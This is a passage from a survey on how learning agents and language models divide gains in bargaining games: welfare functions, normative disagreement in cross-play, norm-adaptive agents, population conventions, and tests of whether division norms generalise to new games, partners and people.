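| Egalitarian | The smaller of v₁ − d₁ and v₂ − d₂ | 1 | **2** | 1.5 |
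| Nash | (v₁ − d₁)(v₂ − d₂) | 4 | 4 | **4.5** |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Each player's gain as a fraction of the most it could gain | 1 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 | **0.75 and 0.75** |

The utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash functions select the efficient outcome with the highest number. The Kalai-Smorodinsky function selects the efficient outcome where the two fractions are equal.

Mathematics alone can't determine which function to use. Multiplying player 2's payoffs by ten, which is like measuring them in smaller units, turns the two outcomes into (4, 10) and (2, 20). The utilitarian and egalitarian functions then swap their choices, although nothing about the players' situation has changed. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions still select the fair coin, but both have drawbacks. Under the Nash function, an increase in the available payoffs can leave one player worse off. The Kalai-Smorodinsky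 choice can depend on outcomes that nobody chooses.

Two developers could therefore have good reasons to train their agents on different functions, and Stastny and colleagues call the resulting conflict normative disagreement. Such disagreement has limits, though. If the two equilibria gave the players (15, 10) and (1, 11), no function that treats the players impartially would select the second. In a symmetric game with equilibria (3, 2) and (2, 3), none of the four functions ranks anything above a fair coin flip between them, which gives each player 2.5 on average.

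### Partners from another training run

Stastny and colleagues tested agents with the partner they had trained with (self-play) and with a partner from a separate training run (cross-play). Two of their four games, the iterated prisoner's dilemma and Coins, have a single obvious cooperative outcome. A third is a repeated version of the asymmetric game above.

The fourth is an asymmetric version of Coins, in which two coins appear at a time. The players can take the "Cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one of them more than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can take the "Disagreement coin". The total reward is highest if both players always go for the Cooperation coin. Under a rule based on both total reward and equality, the player who gains less from the Cooperation coin could sometimes take a Disagreement coin.

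Stastny and colleagues trained some agents with LOLA, which accounts for how a partner learns, and others with approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which punishes a partner who gains by departing from a cooperative policy. They trained some of the tit-for-tat agents to maximise the total reward, and others to maximise the total minus a penalty for the gap between the players' running totals. LOLA has no explicit welfare function, so the researchers sorted the LOLA pairs by the outcomes they reached.

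To avoid favouring one idea of fairness, they scored each pair by whichever welfare function w in the experiment rated it most highly:

$$\text{score} = \max_w \frac{w(\text{result}) - w(\text{failure})}{w(\text{best possible}) - w(\text{failure})}$$

A pair that always reaches (4, 1) scores 5/5 = 1 on total reward. A pair that always reaches (2, 2) also scores 1 on the function that penalises inequality, provided the penalty is large enough to make (2, 2) the best outcome. Pairs that never match score zero. The score therefore penalises agents for failing to agree, not for the principle they agree on.

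In the prisoner's dilemma and ordinary Coins, agents generally cooperated in cross-play too. In the two asymmetric games, scores fell slightly when separately trained agents shared a welfare function and sharply when they did not. LOLA agents, for example, all cooperated with each other in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the asymmetric game separate runs settled on different efficient outcomes. When an agent used to (4, 1) is paired with one used to (2, 2), the first keeps choosing B, the second keeps choosing S, and both get nothing.

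The contrast between shared and different functions is probably cleaner than it would be in practice. Stastny and colleagues discarded tit-for-tat agents that learned (2, 2) despite being trained on total reward. In asymmetric Coins, nearly all the LOLA agents learned fairly equal outcomes, so sorting them into two groups made little difference to their cross-play scores.

### How a fairness claim comes to look like cheating

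In asymmetric Coins, an agent trained on total reward expects both players to take only Cooperation coins. If its partner takes a Disagreement coin, the partner gains by departing from that policy, which is what the agent's test for defection detects. The agent then punishes the partner with a policy that minimises the partner's reward, even though the partner's own rule entitled it to the coin. If both players do this, they can end up waiting without taking any coins.

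In the simpler game, the agents fail without punishing each other. Choosing S against B earns player 2 nothing, so tit-for-tat doesn't count it as defection. But the agent has no other response to a disagreement, so it keeps choosing B.

Stastny and colleagues also prove that strict enforcement can make such failures permanent. Suppose that under each of two norms, players punish a single departure forever. In self-play, nobody departs, so the punishment never happens. If the two players follow different norms, each eventually sees the other break the rules, and from then on neither earns more than it could against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff.

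### Agents that accept more than one division

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive agents, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. Their version of tit-for-tat has a set of acceptable welfare functions and begins with one of them. When the partner does something unexpected, the agent checks whether the partner is following a different welfare function. If so, the agent draws again from its own set. It punishes only behaviour it classes as real defection.

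Suppose two agents both accept the utilitarian and the egalitarian functions, and each draws one of the two with equal probability. Each round of draws then has an even chance of producing a match, so they need two rounds on average. An agent that accepts both functions will also eventually match a partner that accepts only one. But if one agent accepts only the utilitarian function and the other only the egalitarian one, they will never match. In the repeated asymmetric game, agents failed to coordinate only when they accepted no function in common.

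The results for asymmetric Coins are less tidy. The table shows cross-play scores.

| First player's agent | Partner values total reward | Partner also penalises inequality | Partner accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Values total reward** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Also penalises inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Two agents with different fixed functions score 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 in the other. Making one agent flexible raises the worst score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it is. The arrangement probably matters because the players' roles differ. If the player who gains more from Cooperation coins values only the total, and its partner seeks compensation, each follows the principle that favours itself. With the principles reversed, one player would give up coins that the other never tries to take, so they don't conflict.

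However, generosity on both sides doesn't always help. In the simpler game, if player 1 wants equality and player 2 wants the highest total, player 1 chooses S, player 2 chooses B, and both get nothing.

### The price of flexibility

A flexible agent avoids deadlock by accepting the division its partner insists on. If player 1 accepts either division and player 2 accepts only (2, 2), they end up at (2, 2), and player 1 earns half of what it would at (4, 1). The next table shows the long-run payoffs for each combination, ignoring the rounds lost while agents search for a match and assuming that two flexible agents reach each division equally often.

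| | Player 2 accepts only (2, 2) | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts only (4, 1)** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 accepts either** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Each player does best to insist if its partner is flexible, and to be flexible if its partner insists. Developers deciding how flexible to make their agents therefore face their own bargaining problem, much like choosing between high and low demands in the demand game. Stastny and colleagues write that replacing a fixed agent with a flexible one leaves neither side worse off. This is true in the long run if the partner has a single fixed function, but if the partner is already flexible, player 1's payoff falls from 4 to 3 when it becomes flexible too.

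A better method of switching would not remove this trade-off. Suppose player 1 follows a policy that supports (4, 1) as an equilibrium. Player 2 then can't earn more than 1 against it, or (4, 1) would not be an equilibrium. For the same reason, player 1 can't earn more than 2 against a policy that supports (2, 2). When these two policies meet, player 1 therefore gets at most 2 and player 2 at most 1, and either agreement would give each player at least that much. If player 1 softened its policy so that player 2 could get more than 1 by holding out, player 2 would have a reason to hold out.

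Flexible agents also need to tell whether a partner is committed to a principle or follows it only out of self-interest. A selfish partner could follow whichever impartial function favours it, and its behaviour would look the same as a committed partner's. Like the original tit-for-tat, the method also requires each agent to know the other's rewards.

Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to discuss the principles behind a division before choosing one. Later work with language models offers only indirect evidence on whether this would help. In the hospital debates that Chaki and colleagues ran, an agent following an ethical theory made a biased partner's proposals more moderate but did not fully persuade it. Only one agent in each debate had such a theory, however, so the debates did not test agents with different principles of fairness against each other.

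### Conventions among agents with different tastes

A large population can settle a disagreement like this through learning, but the result may depend on which side is larger. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) placed 24 deep reinforcement learners in a field of 685 berry plants in five colours. Each agent earned a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other berry.

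Berries ripen much faster when many plants share their colour, so everyone can eat the most when the whole field is one colour. Agents can replant unripe berries in a different colour, which takes time they could spend eating. They can also use a beam to remove another agent for 200 of an episode's 8,000 steps.

When every plant started out yellow, four equal groups with different favourite colours learned to leave the field yellow. Even a population in which everyone preferred red didn't turn a yellow field red. An established convention can therefore last even when every agent would earn more under another one.

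When the five colours were evenly mixed at the start, four equal groups replanted each other's berries, removed each other more often and ate little. Populations did better when one group was large enough, but this did not guarantee success. In a longer run with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4, each group began by planting its own colour. The blue group later switched to planting red, the largest group's favourite, and the yellow group eventually did the same.

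The red group gained most because it earned twice as much per berry as the others. But an agent that eats more than twice as many berries as before is better off even if it never gets its favourite again. The smaller groups could therefore gain by supporting red, just as player 2 in the asymmetric game does better with 1 than with nothing.

Factors unrelated to fairness also influenced which colour won. With four equal groups, the winner was the colour that Köster and colleagues had made brightest on the agents' screens. A minority of 8 could win against a majority of 16 if its members gained much more from their favourite colour. Conventions became more complete when the researchers disabled the beam. In Perolat and colleagues' apple game, by contrast, removing rivals had helped preserve the resource.

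No population that started with a mixed field turned it entirely one colour. Once about 58 per cent of the plants matched, agents stopped replanting, even if the majority colour was their favourite, because each did better by eating and leaving the rest of the replanting to others.

Köster and colleagues also tested whether agents could adjust to a changing group. They trained twelve networks, five of which preferred red, three blue, two green and two yellow, and filled the 24 places in each episode by drawing from them at random, so some episodes had unusually many agents with the same taste. The agents could have supported whichever colour suited the current group, but they did not learn to switch between episodes. All twelve networks had trained in the same pool, so adjusting to partners from a separate run would probably have been even harder.

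### Language models from different developers

Language models from different developers are trained separately but on much of the same human writing, so they may share some conventions. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four older Llama and Qwen models play the battle of the sexes for 50 rounds in all twelve mixed pairings. Without step-by-step reasoning, eleven pairings settled mostly or entirely on the outcome that paid player A 2 and player B 1, whichever model was player A. Player B's instructions showed that it would earn more from the other outcome.

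These models avoided deadlock, but they may simply share a habit of choosing the first option listed, which was also Player A's preferred option, rather than agree on what is fair. Some models do not give way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Akata and others in which GPT-4 chose its own preferred option in every round and never learned to take turns, which people usually do, so two such players with opposite preferences would never match.

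In the demand game, language models tend to make compatible demands. Affonso paired 16 models with one another and found that their average demands ranged from 32 to 51 per cent of the total. No two of these averages add up to more than 102 per cent, so clashes should be uncommon even between models that have not played each other before. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another test without communication, in which GPT-oss-120B played against recorded human choices. The players assigned disks to one side or the other, and both lost 20 per cent of a disk's value if they disagreed. The model did about as well as a cooperative player.

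When models can talk, mixed pairs sometimes do better than pairs of copies. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, gave two models a shared supply of resources for their private projects. Each model could send up to five messages before both placed their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any resource, both earned nothing. The table shows what each pair earned as a percentage of the highest possible joint reward.

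| Pair | Goals conflict strongly | Goals fully compatible |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-5 mini | 68.2 | 94.0 |
| Two Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.7 | 91.1 |
| Two Qwen 3.5 Flash | 56.8 | 76.1 |
| Claude and GPT | 79.8 | 97.9 |
| GPT and Qwen | 74.0 | 87.4 |
| Qwen and Claude | 63.8 | 85.1 |

When goals conflicted, every mixed pair did at least as well as either of its models did when paired with a copy of itself. Yao and colleagues suggest that differences in behaviour help in that case. When goals were compatible, pairing a stronger model with Qwen mostly lowered the result.

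Having the same training did little to help copies that couldn't talk. Under strong conflict, they earned only 18.0 per cent of the possible reward without messages, compared with 63.2 per cent with them. But some pairs that could talk agreed to split the resources equally when a different division would have earned them more.

A model's instructions can bring back disagreement over norms. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), language models bargained on behalf of automated and human-driven vehicles. They agreed in 32 per cent of trials when both had aggressive objectives and in 99 per cent when both had fairness objectives. A fairness objective on only one side also helped, but the effect again depended on the role, with agreement in 84 per cent of trials when the fair side represented the automated vehicles and 55 per cent when it represented the human-driven ones. *Emergent Risks in Generative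 Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave three agents norms from different cultural communities, chosen to conflict, and describes disagreements that persist when there is no arbitrator.

Even when separately trained models always reach a deal, how they split the gains can depend on which company developed them. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts in which delay reduced the value of a deal. All 1,440 negotiations between leading models from different developers ended in agreement. The table shows the buyer's percentage of the gains, including when each model was paired with itself.

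| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 37.9 | 54.3 | 59.1 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 43.0 | 53.9 | 61.2 |
| **Qwen3-Max** | 66.4 | 79.0 | 91.4 |

A nearly equal split between copies of a model is weak evidence of how that model will do against others. Gemini divided the gains almost evenly with itself, but took 79 per cent when it bought from Qwen. Liang and Xu call Gemini the strongest model in mixed pairings, partly because it averaged 66.7 per cent as a buyer. Qwen's weakness as a seller raises that average. When GPT-5.2 was the seller, Qwen got a larger share than Gemini did.

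The models' divisions were also closer to equal than theory predicts. Liang and Xu told each model how much value it would lose with every round of delay. In the mixed pairings, a patient buyer facing an impatient seller got 81 per cent of the gains, against 91 per cent in equilibrium. An impatient buyer facing a patient seller got 46 per cent, against 13 per cent in equilibrium. Reversing which side was patient still changed the buyer's share by about 35 percentage points, compared with 7 to 18 points for swapping which developer's model was the buyer.

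## Do learned division norms carry over to new games and populations?

Agents from separate training runs can fail to agree even when they play the game they both trained on. An agent in everyday use would also face changed versions of that game, other games with the same kind of conflict, and partners unlike any it trained with. Each change needs its own test, because an agent can cope with one and fail at another.

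| What changes | Sign that a norm has carried over | Sign of a habit tied to one setting |
|---|---|---|
| The stakes or the wording | The agent divides in the same proportions, and adjusts if refusing a deal starts to pay more | Its choices depend on what the moves are called or which one comes first in the list |
| The game | It chooses the division that the same principle selects in the new game | It repeats a move that looks like one from training, whatever the move now does |
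| The partners | It shares with strangers who share, and stops if they take advantage | It shares only with copies of itself, or lets any stranger exploit it |

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes two further checks. If a group maintains a pattern as a norm, the pattern should disappear when members lose the means to reward or punish each other. Repeated runs from similar starting conditions should also settle on different patterns, since otherwise the situation alone fixes the outcome. The paper cites a survey of over 300 Indian villages where nearly everyone within a village divided crops between landowner and labourer on the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall.

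The effect of removing punishment on trained agents depends on whether they are still learning. A proposer that learned to offer half, whether from refusals or from a reward for equality, will keep doing so after its training ends, even with a responder that accepts anything. Anagnou and Salge call such a pattern an emulated regularity, because nothing in the agent's new environment maintains it.

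### Different stakes and different words

People mostly keep their division norms when the stakes change, as the pooled ultimatum experiments showed. Whether a Q-learner does depends on how the designer defined its moves. If the moves are shares, a trained agent that offers half will still offer half when the pie doubles, because its table has no entry for the size of the pie. If the moves are amounts, an agent that learned to offer 50 points out of 100 will still offer 50 when the pie is 200, which is only a quarter.

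Language models can be very sensitive to wording. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed the prompt for the prisoner's dilemma one step at a time. The larger of their four models almost always cooperated as long as the moves were called Cooperate and Defect, even after the payoffs were rescaled. When they renamed the moves Circle and Square, all four models switched to an erratic mixture of moves. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026) cites a related finding by Tewolde and others, whose models consistently defected in one-round dilemmas when the prompt contained no loaded language.

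Even the order in which the moves are listed can change how much a model cooperates. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve small open-weight models in several classic games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, listing the two moves in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1.

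However, most such changes had no clear effect. Presenting the same information differently changed behaviour significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the content, for example by describing the agent as self-interested, did so in 56 of 111. The effects of changing the content are weaker evidence against a norm, since a new instruction can give an agent a good reason to act differently.

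### Does the model recognise the game?

Language models are trained on text about the ultimatum game, including how people usually play it, so a model that plays fairly may be reproducing that text. Renaming the game and its moves makes recall harder, but the structure might still prompt the familiar answer. A stricter test changes the payoffs so that this answer is a mistake.

Bin Tareaf did this by giving responders 40 points out of 100 whenever they refused an offer. Each model faced a fixed series of offers between 10 and 50 points, so the result did not depend on what its own proposers offered. The table shows the thresholds that different kinds of responder should use, assuming a proposer still gets nothing after a refusal. The inequity-averse responders follow the Fehr-Schmidt formula, with weights a for envy and b for guilt.

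| Responder | Ordinary game | Refusing pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Wants only its own payoff | Accepts any positive offer | Refuses under 40 |
| Inequity-averse, a = 0.6, b = 0.3 | Refuses under 27 | Refuses under 40 |
| Inequity-averse, a = 0.6, b = 0.7 | Refuses under 27 | Refuses under 33 |
| Repeats a remembered human threshold | Refuses under about a third | Refuses under about a third |

Only one of the twelve models, a small version of DeepSeek's R1 and the only one trained to reason, set its acceptance threshold at 40. It refused offers of 10 to 37 in over 95 per cent of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. It therefore responded to the new payoffs, but we can't tell whether it cared about equality, because a selfish responder and a mildly inequity-averse one would choose the same threshold.

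The other models did worse. Qwen3-14B raised its threshold only from 25 to 33, and Qwen2.5-14B lowered its threshold from 33 to 10. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even taking 10 points when refusing would have given it 40.

Qwen3-32B had no clear threshold in the ordinary game, but in the altered one it refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf attributes this to a memorised human threshold. A strong dislike of being ahead would also put the threshold at about 33, as the third row shows. But both explanations also predict a threshold in the ordinary game, where memory should help most, so neither accounts for the whole pattern.

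The repeated prisoner's dilemma provides clearer evidence of recall. People tend to defect more in the last round because their partner can no longer retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating always earned more than defecting. Qwen3-32B then cooperated in each of the first nine rounds but still defected in 32 per cent of final rounds.

Recognising a game does not determine how a model plays it, though. When Bin Tareaf asked the models to name the games, their answers did not predict their behaviour. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that even models that know the prisoner's dilemma literature can't easily win from memory against unfamiliar opponents that move partly at random. Today's leading models are much stronger than the ones Bin Tareaf tested and might adjust better to changed payoffs, but that is a guess based on the success of the one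 reasoning model in the comparison.

### From one game to another

A norm stored in a Q-table can't transfer to a different game. Zheng and colleagues' agents, for example, store values for offers and thresholds in the ultimatum game, and none of these apply to the moves of a common-pool game. An agent can transfer a norm only if it represents both games in a common form, such as the text that a language model reads.

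The choice of games also determines what a test can show. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation produces both the largest total and equal payoffs, so an agent that learns to cooperate there could have learned to value either. The asymmetric game that Stastny and colleagues used separates the two, because (4, 1) gives the largest total and (2, 2) gives equal payoffs. The ultimatum game also separates them, because every accepted offer produces the same total and an agent that values only the total has no reason to prefer an equal split.

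In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi trained a small language model on the iterated prisoner's dilemma and tested it on four other two-player games with new names for the moves. Some versions learned from their own payoff and others from a moral reward, which was either the sum of both players' payoffs or a penalty for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated.

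With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating raises the total by 1 point whatever the partner does, so a model rewarded for the total should cooperate even with one that always defects. The penalty alone gives a model no reason to cooperate with a defector or to retaliate. If the model also values its own payoff and the penalty exceeds 1 point, it does best in each round by playing tit-for-tat. The choice of moral reward therefore affects how well a model can protect itself against selfish strangers. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites studies in which moral training encouraged cooperation but could make models easier to exploit.

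Some of the moral strategies carried over to several of the new games. But when Tennant and colleagues swapped the names that the model had seen in training, its behaviour changed. A model that had learned only a rule about payoffs would have made the same choices whichever names were used, so part of what this model learned probably depended on the names.

Of the four new games, Bach or Stravinsky, also called the battle of the sexes, is the closest to a division problem. In its usual form, the two players earn the same total whichever event they attend together, and only the division differs. The rule of maximising the total therefore gives a model no basis for choosing who gets the larger share. Success in this game would show that the model can coordinate, but not that it has a norm for dividing.

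*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar, and the training too long, to show that the model had learned something general. It makes a similar point about work that trained a model on examples instead of rewards and stayed within particular games. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained GPT-4o this way, on the best choices in a single dilemma game. One set of choices came from a formula that gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way, much as Kant-Q does for the fishing agents.

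None of these studies trains agents on one division game and tests them on another, so there is no direct evidence here that a norm for dividing carries over between games. Trust-and-Split and Split No-Comm would be a natural pair for such a test because they split contested items by the same rule, but Piche and colleagues report results only for agents trained on the game they were playing. A direct test would train a model on one game, have it play the other under new names, and compare it with an untrained copy and a selfishly trained one. It should also include a game in which an equal split does not give the largest total payoff.

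### Melting Pot

Researchers have done much more to test agents with unfamiliar partners. The best-known tests for reinforcement learners come from Melting Pot, which *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced with about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) expanded it. Agents have unlimited time to train in a game world. The test then places them in the same world with bots they have never met, so it mainly measures how they cope with new partners.

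Some scenarios put a few bots into a group of mostly tested agents, which shows whether the group's cooperation withstands newcomers. Others put a few tested agents into a group of mostly bots, which shows whether the agents can adapt to the bots' conventions.

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 public competition that used four of these worlds. Three involve some kind of division, but none of the four has players name shares of a fixed sum.

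| World | What the players divide | Example of a test with unfamiliar bots |
|---|---|---|
| Allelopathic Harvest | Whose favourite berry colour fills the field | Joining a population that plants red |
| Clean Up | Who cleans and who eats | Joining a population that takes turns |
| Territory: Rooms | Space that yields reward | Living next to an aggressor |
| Prisoner's Dilemma Arena | Nothing directly | Joining bots that defect forever after one or more defections |

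The contest score was the tested agents' average reward, scaled so that the worst baseline method scored 0 and the best scored 1. It did not measure fairness. For example, if the worst baseline earns 10 points and the best earns 60, tested agents score 1 when they and the bots they play with earn 60 each. They score 1.2 when they earn 70 each by leaving the bots with nothing.

Eight of the 23 teams in the final scored above 1 across 51 new scenarios. Trivedi and colleagues found that the bots often did badly when they met the high-scoring entries. In one recorded game, two tested agents removed the only bot and then shared the territory, a workable division that included only their own group.

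The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the winning entry, which used separate hand-written rules for each world instead of learning. In Territory: Rooms, its agents began by turning and firing a beam in a fixed sequence. If a neighbour did not do the same, the rules classed it as a bot and made it a target. In Allelopathic Harvest, the agents replanted berries in one fixed colour. The team submitted one version for red and one for green, so neither could adapt to whichever colour the local population preferred.

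Trained entries were less prone to this problem than hand-written ones, but they did not avoid it. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the contest by estimating how well each entry handled particular demands, such as reciprocating or following a convention. The highest-scoring entries stood out mainly in scenarios that made none of these demands, and some lower-scoring entries were better at both reciprocating and following conventions. These estimates are uncertain because few scenarios tested some of the abilities, but they are still a good reason not to treat a high contest score as evidence of a norm that works with strangers.

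### Language-model agents among strangers

A successor contest changed the setting and the partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five types of social situation, including haggling and collective action by workers. Teams did not know the final scenarios or partners when they wrote the code that guided a language model's choices. The five best entries also played against each other.

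Some agents did moderately well at negotiation but struggled to persuade others or enforce norms. The contest measured whether agents made both sides better off, which is only part of dividing fairly. For example, if a seller's cost is $30 and a buyer would pay up to $50, both gain at a price of $31, but the buyer gets 95 per cent of the combined gain.

Population size can also change which convention agents adopt. Anagnou and Salge describe work by Flint and others in which language models repeatedly had to agree on one of two words. In small populations, different runs could end with different words. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same one. This threshold ranged from two to about ten thousand agents, depending on the model and the words. A large population may therefore reach a different convention from one that lasts in a small test group.

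Bin Tareaf tested how large a stubborn minority had to be to overturn an agreed name. A minority of 20 per cent was enough for two models, while five needed at least 30 per cent. The human threshold is between 21 and 25 per cent. These experiments used arbitrary words, so they don't show how a population would respond to a minority demanding larger shares.

Agents can also pass norms on to newcomers through advice. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes that Anagnou and Salge discuss, twelve copies of a language model decided how much to give each other. The more successful half survived each game, and new agents read the survivors' advice before writing their own strategies. Over ten generations, giving increased among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among copies of GPT-4o. But all the newcomers ran on the same model as the survivors, so they differed less from them than agents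 from another developer would.

### Playing with people

The partners in both Melting Pot and its contest were bots. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that the bots' earnings could hint at how trained agents would affect people, but people may respond differently from the bots.

The allocator that Koster and colleagues trained with simulated players also worked with people, but it set the players' shares and did not have to bargain for one of its own.

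An agent might treat people fairly as a proposer but clash with them as a responder. People would accept nearly all offers from the Q-learners that settled on equal shares in Zheng and colleagues' study. As responders, however, the same agents would refuse the average human offer, which is below half. If such an agent met a person only once, it would lose the deal by refusing, because the person could not make a better offer.
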